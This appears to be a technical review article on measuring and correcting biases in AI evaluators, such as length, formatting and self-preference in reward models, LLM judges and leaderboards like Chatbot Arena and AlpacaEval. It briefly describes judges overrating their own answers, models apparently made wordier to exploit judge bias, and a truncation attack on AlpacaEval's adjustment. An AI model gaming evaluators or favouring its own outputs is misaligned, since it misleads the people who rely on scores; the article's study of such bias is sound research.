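# Correcting known biases in AI evaluators: statistical adjustment and retraining on altered data

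## Biased evaluators and the two ways to correct them

An AI evaluator is a system that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Developers rely on evaluators because paying people to read the outputs is slow and expensive. Comparing two versions of a chatbot on ten thousand questions, for example, means reading twenty thousand answers. But many evaluators give higher scores to answers that are long or full of bullet points and bold type, whether or not the length and formatting help the reader. Researchers can correct such a bias in two ways. They can adjust the scores afterwards without changing the evaluator, or they can change the examples it learns from and retrain it.

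AI evaluators include reward models and judges. A reward model learns from records of which answers people preferred, and gives each new answer a score. A company training an assistant might have it write several replies to a question about a broken boiler, score them with the reward model, and then train the assistant to write more replies like the high-scoring ones. A judge is a general language model prompted to compare or score answers. A shop owner who gives a language model two drafts of a refund email and asks which is better is using it as a judge.

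A grader marks answers one at a time. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an imaginary researcher, Florence, who marks a hundred model answers by hand on a ten-point scale. She tires of it and hands the job to a language model, along with her marking scheme and a few marked examples. One of her questions asks which part of their aircraft wartime statisticians chose to reinforce. An answer that names the areas with the fewest bullet holes but doesn't say why gets about 3 points. For a top mark, it must also explain that planes hit there often did not come back.

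A leaderboard ranks whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Because people cast the votes, the evaluator here is the scoring rule, and whatever sways the voters also affects its scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models and leaderboards usually rest on the same piece of statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every competitor has a score, and the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

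P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

Competitors with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's choices as probable as possible. In a reward model, the competitors are answers, and a neural network computes each score from the question and the answer. On a leaderboard, the competitors are AI models. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the fit in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* as a logistic regression that codes the left-hand model in each vote as +1 and the right-hand model as −1.

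This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one question changes no predicted choice, so human comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward model's scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The formula also ranks all competitors on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Dubois and colleagues note in *Skewed Score* that language models used as graders do produce such cycles.

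### What counts as a bias

A bias feature is a measurable property of an answer that affects the evaluator's score more or less than it should. Measuring the property is often trivial. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses counts of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. Deciding how much the property should affect the score is harder.

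One way to start measuring an evaluator's bias is to compare its scores for answers of equal quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) does this for self-bias, the tendency of a judge to overrate its own writing. It predicts the judge's score from a human score for the same answer, plus a bonus if the judge wrote it. In the paper's illustration, the judge's score is 0.8 times the human score and the bonus is 0.25. An answer that humans rate at 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did, and the difference of 0.25 is the bias. Average scores alone can't isolate this bias because they also reflect the quality of the answers. The gap between the judge's average score for its own answers and its average for other models' answers understates the bias if the judge writes worse answers, and overstates it if the judge writes better ones. Measuring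 length bias also requires an outside measure of quality, because an evaluator has this bias if the longer of two equally good answers tends to get the higher score.

That outside measure can be human preference or correctness, which are different targets. Some researchers choose a third target that needs no outside measure and want the feature to have no influence.

If the target is human agreement, a feature should sway the evaluator exactly as much as it sways people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use this target in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, counted how often evaluators chose the exaggerated version, and took the rate at which people chose it as the ideal. If the target is indifference, the feature should not affect the score at all. Many corrections aim at this in practice by estimating how much weight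 the feature carries in the score and subtracting it. If the target is fixed correctness, longer answers may score higher because they are more often right, but not for any other reason. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 20 points.

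Whether an evaluator counts as biased towards lists depends heavily on which of these targets is used. Suppose someone asks about the health benefits of exercise and gets the same content twice, once as a sentence and once as a numbered list. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, and that people chose it about as often. Judged by human agreement, these reward models have almost no bias towards lists, and it is reasonable to find a list easier to read. They are badly biased if the target is indifference, because they should then have chosen the list half the time. Fixed correctness leads to the same conclusion as indifference for this pair, since both versions are equally true, but the two targets can differ over a larger collection of answers. If list answers happened to be right more often, an evaluator that scored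 only truth would score lists higher on average. A correction that forced the average gap to zero would then lower the scores of correct answers.

The choice of target matters in practice. When the same researchers retrained the reward models to reduce their preference for lists, the share of pairs on which the models' choices differed from people's rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With only 100 human-judged pairs per feature, that rise could be chance, but correcting a preference that people share would be expected to push the figure in that direction. People did not share the models' preference for length. Reward models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. An engineer aiming for indifference would stop at 50%, and the model would still choose the padded version much more often than people do.

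Human agreement is also a flawed standard, because people are not reliable judges of truth. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. An evaluator that matched those ratings perfectly would have the same bias.

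### How length reaches the verdict

A causal diagram helps show what a correction removes. The diagram has boxes for the model, the quality of its answer, the length of its answer and the evaluator's verdict. One path runs from the model to quality and then to the verdict, and this is what an evaluation is supposed to measure. Another runs from the model to length, because some models write more than others, and then to the verdict.

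A mediator is a variable on a path between a cause and its effect. Length is a mediator here because the choice of model changes the length of the answer, and the length changes the evaluator's verdict. The direct effect is the part of a model's advantage that would remain if length were held fixed, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) use this distinction to estimate how often a model would beat a rival if their answers were equally long.

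A confounder, by contrast, is a common cause that makes two variables move together. Suppose a model works through a mathematics problem step by step. The steps make the answer both longer and more likely to be right, so length and favourable verdicts rise together even if length does not affect the evaluator's judgement. Li and colleagues give this example as something their own analysis cannot rule out. Somewhat confusingly, they also call length itself a confounder, while conceding that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". The label matters, though, because correcting for a true confounder leaves the model's own contribution intact, while correcting for a mediator removes something the model really did, and someone has to decide whether the model deserved credit for it.

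There is good evidence that length often carries information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer, as a GPT-4 judge rates it, into two parts. "Desirability" covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, while "information mass" is the amount of information in the answer and tends to grow with length. An answer pasted three times in a row, which made it much longer but added no information, lost to the original more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when asked for detail beat its ordinary answers, which in turn beat its concise ones. So this judge was not simply rewarding length. The experiment shows that the judge rewarded the extra information, but not that readers wanted it.

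In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied nine judges and 5,364 answers. The judges' scores rose with length, but the link effectively disappeared once human scores were taken into account, which suggests the judges rewarded length about as much as people did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the judges, like the reward models, favoured length more than people did (60.1% against 33.7%). The two findings are probably compatible, because the papers used different kinds of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used answers rewritten to be longer, with content that was meant to stay the same. *Play Favorites* used answers as models naturally wrote them, and in those, longer answers usually have more to say. An evaluator can therefore treat natural length sensibly and still overrate padded answers.

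Lamparth and colleagues turn this into a formal test. A feature is spurious if it does not help predict an answer's true quality once the question and all the answer's other features are known. Length is often not spurious by this test, because it is partly informative. The result also depends on the collection of answers being tested, so a feature can be spurious in one collection and informative in another.

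### Adjusting the scores or retraining the evaluator

An adjustment corrects an evaluator's outputs, or the signals inside it, without retraining it. One method uses regression to estimate how much length adds to a score, then subtracts that amount. Another compares only answers of similar length. A third estimates the evaluator's errors from a labelled sample, a set of items scored by both the evaluator and humans. A data intervention retrains the evaluator on altered examples or labels. It usually relies on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer meant to differ only in the bias feature.

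Changing the data makes sense because the bias often starts there. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. A model trained on such data can learn to favor lists as a shortcut. Statistical adjustment leaves that shortcut in the model and is meant to cancel its effect on the score.

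Which method someone can use depends largely on their access to the judge. Many judges are closed, meaning that customers send text to the company's servers and get a verdict back but cannot access the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Outsiders can therefore adjust the verdicts but cannot retrain the judge. Dubois and colleagues note in the AlpacaEval paper that methods for training length bias out of a reward model would not work without changes on a benchmark with a closed judge, while an adjustment like theirs could also be used on a reward model. *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise uses calibration for closed judges and further training for open ones. A leaderboard of human votes is in much the same position as a closed judge, because its voters cannot be retrained.

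Open weights make it possible to retrain a judge or to adjust its internal activity directly. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes finding a direction in each judge's internal activity that tracks length and deleting it, without retraining. The measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, which suggests that the deletion slightly overshot.

### Three jobs for a corrected evaluator

Whether a correction is good enough depends on what the scores are for. People use evaluators to estimate averages such as the mean score of a model's answers, to rank models, and to choose individual answers or train on them.

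If Florence's grader gives every answer two points too many, her estimate of the average is two points too high, but her ranking of models and her pick of the best answer to any question are still right. Subtracting two points corrects the only error. If the grader instead adds two points to long answers and takes two from short ones, and half of the answers are long, the average is exactly right, so checking it would not reveal the bias. But a wordy model will still outscore an equally good terse one by up to four points, and the longest of several answers to one question will have an advantage.

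How accurately an evaluator ranks systems depends on how its errors are distributed among them, as well as on how many it makes. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024) used 48 judges, some of them reward models, to score the answers of 63 systems to 500 instructions, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. Judges that were better at evaluating individual answers were not always better at ranking systems. Errors that affect all systems equally largely cancel out, but a few that consistently favour one system will raise its rank.

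Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that averaging many mediocre verdicts produced a good ranking for some AI judges but not others. They tested five current judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons of nine systems. They measured agreement with individual human votes by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The median kappa was 0.22. For rankings they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, and it ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 depending on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got the ranking nearly right despite a kappa of only 0.30, while GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, did not. Nine systems is a small number, and the low agreement is partly due to noise in the human votes, since each comparison was judged by a single visitor.

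Errors matter more when choosing individual answers than in either of the other jobs, because the user receives only one answer and the errors can't cancel out. Training on the scores is harder still, because it depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different models. Training also changes the answers, so a correction that looks sound on the old answers can fail on the new ones. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward while training a small Llama model, its answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

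## Regression adjustment in model leaderboards

AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard that compares chatbots on 805 fixed instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, supplies the baseline answers and also acts as the judge. For each instruction, it estimates the probability that the new chatbot's answer is better than the baseline answer. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Longer answers tended to raise the win rate, so a developer could move a model up the leaderboard by making it wordier. Dubois and colleagues devised their estimate of the win rate at equal length to prevent this, and other leaderboards later adapted the method.

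### The AlpacaEval regression

The method predicts the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression that has three terms:

P(judge prefers the new answer) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is one number for how much better or worse the chatbot is than the baseline. The instruction term allows for the baseline being stronger on some tasks, such as coding, than on others. The length term is

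φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference)

where φ is a coefficient that the regression estimates, and tanh is an S-shaped function that is steep near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. If an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the tanh is 0.76. At two standard deviations it is 0.96. The formula therefore assumes that a little extra length sways the judge a good deal, and that piling on more adds hardly anything.

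After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recompute each prediction. Suppose a chatbot has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 1, and its answer to an instruction whose term is zero is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76 and the total is 0.36, which the logistic function converts to a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the regression predicts that the chatbot would lose to the baseline at equal length. The adjusted win rate is the average of these recomputed chances over all 805 instructions.

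The researchers estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models together, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change existing scores. Each model therefore has its own length coefficient, estimated by comparing the instructions on which it wrote more than the baseline with those on which it wrote less. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and if A beats B 60% of the time, B beats A 40% of the time. Most simpler fixes, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

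To test the adjustment, the researchers asked six models for answers as detailed or as concise as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. After adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since a model told to be brief can leave out details a reader would want.

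The improvement was smaller for some of the other models. The win rate of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, ranged from 9.2% when concise to 24.4% when verbose before adjustment, and from 18.2% to 30.3% after it. The gap narrowed only from 15 points to 12, but the ratio of the verbose score to the concise score fell proportionally more, from 2.7 to 1.7. Across the six models, the standard deviation of the win rate, as a share of the win rate itself, fell from about 25% to 10%.

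Models that wrote short answers gained the most on the leaderboard. One older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Open models trained on preference data lost the most. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have been exploiting the length bias, though the rankings alone can't show that.

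### When short answers are also bad answers

The same researchers tried to fool their own method by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The adjustment raised the win rate of these answers from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%.

The researchers left only good answers at full length, so short length and poor quality coincide almost perfectly in these data. Because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. But the shortened answers would not have been as good as the others even with the missing text restored.

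To correct this, the researchers regularised the length coefficient by adding a weak penalty on large values, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only to explain the rest. This lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. They found that the penalty did not perceptibly change the scores of models that weren't cheating.

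Truncation is an artificial attack, but a model could produce a milder version of the same pattern without anyone gaming the leaderboard. If a model gives a one-line refusal whenever it can't do a task, its short answers will also be its worst ones. The regression can't separate this effect from a judge's bias against short answers.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, Li and colleagues applied the same idea to Chatbot Arena, where the votes come from people. They added four features of each answer to the Bradley–Terry regression: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The last three are often called markdown, after the notation that chatbots use to produce them. The formula becomes

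P(A beats B) = logistic(A's score − B's score + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where each z measures how far the two answers differ on one feature and each γ is the weight of that feature in the vote. The new scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched on all four features.

For each feature, the researchers divide the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A 20-token gap therefore becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. They then put the features on a common scale. Unlike in AlpacaEval, one set of style coefficients applies to every model.

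LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the original posting of this work, gives the coefficients as 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If two models have equal scores and one answer is a standard deviation longer on this scale, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning. The same difference in bold type gives a 50.5% chance. The coefficients depend on which features are in the regression. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

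Some models moved a long way:

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After adjustment, the three models tied for sixth place ranked 4th, 11th and 18th. Claude 3 Opus gained more from adjusting for markdown than for length, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. A model's movement depends on both how unusual its style is and how much that style sways voters.

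### Sentiment control

In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, had a public dispute with Meta over a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model that had done well on the leaderboard. According to a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emojis and tone. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of the chatbots' side of each conversation into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

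The coefficients for tone were much smaller than the 0.238 for length, at 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero. The adjustment still lowered the ranks of the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3, which were known for their emotional style, and raised that of Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and merely negative ones 65% of the time, which doesn't fit a simple preference for cheerfulness. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that this comes from people who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and reward it for doing so. A single coefficient for harshness can't distinguish these requested roasts from answers that were simply rude.

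### How Arena uses the adjustment in 2026

Arena's leaderboard has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RSI Arena*. But the leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the plain Bradley–Terry ranking as its default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's public data includes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version of its other leaderboards, such as those for web development and generated images.

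Arena has also used the regression to correct for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-to-one chats into blind comparisons between two random models. These votes favoured the model on the left of the screen, and also models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Correcting for the left-hand advantage is much easier to justify than correcting for length, because an answer's position on the screen has no bearing on its quality.

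### Does one coefficient fit every question?

These regressions assume that a feature affects every vote equally once the researchers have chosen a scale for it. The most detailed check is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, taken from the French government's chatbot arena, Compar:IA. In a regression with five formatting features, the odds of winning rose by 19% when an answer had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, which would raise an even chance to about 54%.

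The assumption that the effects of formatting features add up held fairly well. The researchers tested all ten pairs of features for combined effects, such as bold type mattering more in an answer with headings. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and including them did not improve the predictions.

The assumption that formatting has a constant effect on votes did much worse. Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Code blocks helped in coding questions (+13%) and seemed to hurt in writing tasks (−6%), so the average effect over all questions was close to zero. The figures for individual tasks are rough, because the questions were sorted by simple keyword rules that left about a third of them in "other". Still, the pattern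 is what one would expect if formatting is useful in some places and pointless in others. In that case, an average coefficient treats a model that uses formatting only where it helps much like one that uses it everywhere.

Length also mattered less among longer answers, where a standard step in length went with only 6% higher odds of winning, compared with 45% among shorter answers. Zilinskas and colleagues measured length as the raw difference in tokens, which makes this kind of nonlinearity likely. AlpacaEval's tanh and Arena's division by the sum are both attempts to correct for it, but they rest on different assumptions. Arena's formula treats 100 tokens against 80 the same as 1,000 against 800, while AlpacaEval's gives the larger gap much more weight. The published tests don't establish which is closer to how people or judges behave.

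Coefficients also vary between leaderboards. For *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant, then asked people to compare the results in two rounds of voting. They fitted Chatbot Arena's four features separately in each round. The coefficient for lists was 0.294 in the first round and 0.222 in the second, compared with 0.031 on Chatbot Arena in 2024. The coefficient for bold fell from 0.223 to −0.007 within weeks. The estimates are imprecise because the rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 votes, and chance could explain the drop for bold. It probably doesn't explain the gap for lists, since the 95% intervals in both rounds lie above the 2024 value. Using the 2024 coefficients on this leaderboard would have corrected far too little for lists.

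### Causes that the regression leaves out

When something like step-by-step reasoning makes answers both longer and better, a regression that controls only for length attributes part of its effect to length. The length coefficient will then be too large, and the adjusted scores will be too low for models that write long answers and too high for models that don't.

Including a score for each model deals with part of this problem, because the scores can account for the difference if better models are generally wordier. In *chatbot arena analysis*, Andy Liu (2026) fit a regression to about 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes using eleven features of style and no information about which models were competing. Given one winning and one losing comparison, it could tell which was which 65.6% of the time. When he looked only at models with similar overall win rates, this fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient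 for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent effect of length had arisen because wordier models were often better.

Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when two models are evenly matched is too strong. An accuracy of 58.5% is not much better than guessing, and two models with the same overall record can still give answers of very different quality to a particular question. Adding model scores to the full regression in *What Wins a Vote?* cut the figure for bold from 29% to 11%, but even the 11% may include cases in which a model used more bold type in its better answers.

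The estimated effect of one feature can also include the effects of others that tend to appear with it. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the effects of headings and lists each shrank by about 60% when they included all five formatting features in the regression together. Adding length and measures of language, such as variety of vocabulary, roughly halved the effect of bold. This overlap makes it hard to isolate the effect of bold type, but it is less of a problem for the ranking, which depends on the features' combined effect.

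The ranking depends on which features the regression includes. When it included only formatting, the adjusted scores correlated with the raw scores at 0.967. When it also included length and language, the correlation was 0.931, and 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and its GPT-5.3 rose 43. There is no obvious point to stop adding features, and adjusting for each new one may also remove real differences in quality.

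Omitting a cause from a logistic regression can distort its estimates even if that cause is unrelated to the other predictors. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 on the log-odds scale, and the judge adds 2 to whichever answer it sees first. A then wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, A wins 61% of the time overall, and a regression that leaves out the order will estimate A's advantage as only 0.45.

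*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shrinkage remains when researchers have a judge read every pair in both orders and average the results, a common remedy for position bias. When two answers are close in quality, a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time appears to have only 36% of its true sensitivity to quality. With a single judge, this mostly moves the scores closer together without changing their order. It is a bigger problem when a leaderboard combines several judges and gives more weight to those that seem more sensitive. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, including position in the regression changed the top-ranked model from an early Claude model to GPT-4, which human voters also ranked first.

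### Is style part of quality?

Even if a regression had the correct functional form and included every relevant variable, it would only estimate how people would vote if the answers were equal in style. Whether this makes the ranking fairer depends on whether style is part of what makes an answer good.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on human votes that adjusts for length, markdown and the time each answer took to load. Slower answers won more often, and Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models were slower because they worked through a problem before answering, and these versions did better than their faster counterparts on difficult questions. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from joint second to seventh. The adjustment may therefore have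 penalised the model for thinking that improved its answers.

On the same leaderboard, some models, including OpenAI's o3, often returned plain text instead of markdown when Scale AI queried them through their APIs, and they ranked lower. Adjusting for markdown moved o3 from ninth to fifth. The adjustment makes sense for someone who wants to compare what the models know and will format the text anyway, but it is misleading for someone who will show the answers to customers exactly as they arrive.

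A list of style features can easily include matters of substance. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of chatbots by clinicians, uses the Arena method to separate "superficial attributes" from "core informational quality", and its style features include whether an answer has citations. But citations are not superficial, because a doctor can use one to check a claim about a drug before prescribing it. A citation may be bad, but the regression only records whether there is one. On some other leaderboards, the choice of features barely matters. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which compares coding assistants, adjusted for the length of the suggested code and the delay before it appears, and the broad tiers of its ranking hardly changed.

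Regression adjustment can substantially change a headline result. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The best assistant trained by an AI agent scored 1,161, while the version NVIDIA's engineers trained from the same base model scored 1,182. After adjustment for length and formatting, they scored 1,094 and 1,095. The agent matched the engineers if the extra length and formatting were padding, but not if they made the answers more useful.

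### What agreement with human voters proves

The main evidence that AlpacaEval's adjustment improved its ranking is a comparison with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98 when Dubois and colleagues adjusted for length. The improvement is probably real, but its p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlation was also high to begin with, as it tends to be when the models range from very weak to very strong.

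The Arena ranking in this comparison did not control for style, so it reflected any preference voters had for longer responses. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and say it probably has biases. A few months later, Arena's operators found that longer responses tended to win more votes and began adjusting for length.

Suppose an automatic judge scores each model by its quality plus *a* times the length of its answers, and human voters score it by quality plus *b* times that length. The two rankings agree best when *a* equals *b*, so setting *a* to zero brings them closer together only if *b* is less than roughly half of *a*. The rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is good evidence that length affected the judge's scores much more than the voters'. It doesn't show whether length affected the voters too much. If the judge and voters had shared the bias equally, a correct adjustment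 would have lowered the correlation.

*Decentralized Arena* (2025), an automatic leaderboard, adopted Arena's four style features and compared its ranking with Arena's style-controlled one. Controlling for all four features gave the best results. But this doesn't show that the adjustment removes only bias, because two rankings adjusted for the same features may agree more closely even if the adjustment also removes some quality. Automated evaluators can also pick up biases from the people whose preferences they draw on. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has offered rankings by reward models that draw on millions of its users' preferences.

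A better check would use a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, such as tests with right and wrong answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven sets of results from such tests. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven than the raw ranking did. For the broadest of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The drops from the formatting adjustment alone were small enough to be chance, and some of the comparisons covered only ten or so models. But the results show no sign of the higher correlations we would expect if the adjustment mainly removed bias.

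These tests are an imperfect standard too, because they measure knowledge and reasoning, while people also use chatbots for advice and writing, where a clear layout may matter a good deal. In the most dramatic case, on Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but it couldn't be checked against the Epoch index because neither model had a score there.

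Existing votes can't show how much of style's effect is bias. That would take an experiment in which people compare answers with the same content but different presentation. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run such randomised trials. Until someone does so on a large scale, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see which models' ranks depend on the adjustment.

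## Stratification, matching and reweighting

A regression needs a formula for how length affects each verdict, and the formula may be wrong. Stratification avoids the formula by sorting the comparisons into groups, called strata, calculating the win rate in each, and averaging those rates with weights the analyst chooses. Matching and importance weighting also change which comparisons count, or how much. All of these methods require overlap, meaning the data must contain enough comparable answers at each length.

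### The length-balanced win rate

In 2024 Viet Hoang Tran Duong proposed a stratified win rate for AlpacaEval. It divides the prompts into two strata, those where the chatbot's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter. The length-balanced win rate is the simple average of the win rates in the two strata, regardless of how many prompts each contains.

Suppose a chatbot writes a longer answer than the baseline on 725 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and wins 60% of those comparisons. On the other 80 it writes the shorter answer and wins 40%. Its raw win rate is (725 × 60% + 80 × 40%) ÷ 805, or 58%, which suggests it is better than the baseline. Its balanced win rate is (60% + 40%) ÷ 2, or 50%, which shows no advantage.

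The balanced figure is also much less certain. Each of the 80 prompts now counts about nine times as much as each of the 725, so chance results on a few prompts affect the figure more. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, rises from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. An ordinary sample of about 288 prompts would be just as precise, so balancing reduces precision as much as discarding almost two-thirds of the data would.

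Balancing removes the length bias only if the boost a chatbot gets from its longer answers equals the penalty on its shorter ones. Suppose its longer answers are 300 words longer than the baseline's, while its shorter ones are only 10 words shorter. If the judge's bias adds 15 points to the win rate in the longer stratum and subtracts 1 point in the shorter one, the balanced rate is still 7 points too high. Narrower strata would reduce this error, but each would contain fewer prompts.

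The prompts in the two strata may differ in other ways too. A chatbot might be brief mainly on coding problems and also be bad at coding, in which case its 40% reflects its coding ability as well as length. AlpacaEval's regression includes a term for the difficulty of each prompt, but the balanced rate doesn't adjust for difficulty.

Dubois and colleagues compared balancing with their regression and with a "length-normalised" rate, which divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length:

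| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation when asked to be brief or wordy | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |

Regression beat balancing on all three measures. The gap in correlation is modest and, with only 38 models, could be partly due to chance. The gap under truncation, the attack that shortens all but the good answers, is much too large to be explained by chance.

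Thin strata explain most of this gap. After truncation, almost every answer falls in the shorter stratum and loses. The longer stratum contains only the few surviving answers that are a little longer than the baseline's, and all of them are good. Suppose 27 of 30 such answers win, while the other 775 answers all lose. The raw win rate is 3%, but the balanced rate is 45%, because the 30 answers count as much as the other 775. In the actual test, the balanced rate rose to 44.5%.

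A stratum can be this small without any cheating. If a wordy model writes the shorter answer on only eight prompts, changing one of those eight verdicts moves its balanced win rate by more than six percentage points. Regression is less sensitive to single verdicts because it uses the size of every length difference to estimate the effect of length, but that estimate depends on the assumed formula being right.

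### Matching answers by length

Matching pairs each answer with another of similar length, so the judge never compares answers of very different lengths. Hu and colleagues did this in AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. For example, the judge compares a chatbot's 350-word answer with the reference of 200 to 400 words.

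The researchers checked the results against human votes on GPT-4's own answers, written in three styles. When they asked GPT-4 to be concise, people preferred its answers to the ordinary baseline only 10.8% of the time, but to length-matched references 29.6% of the time. The judge preferred them to the matched references 28.4% of the time. For the other two styles, both more detailed, the judge also came within about a point of the human figure. On the unmatched pairs, its raw win rates were 3 to 5 points too high.

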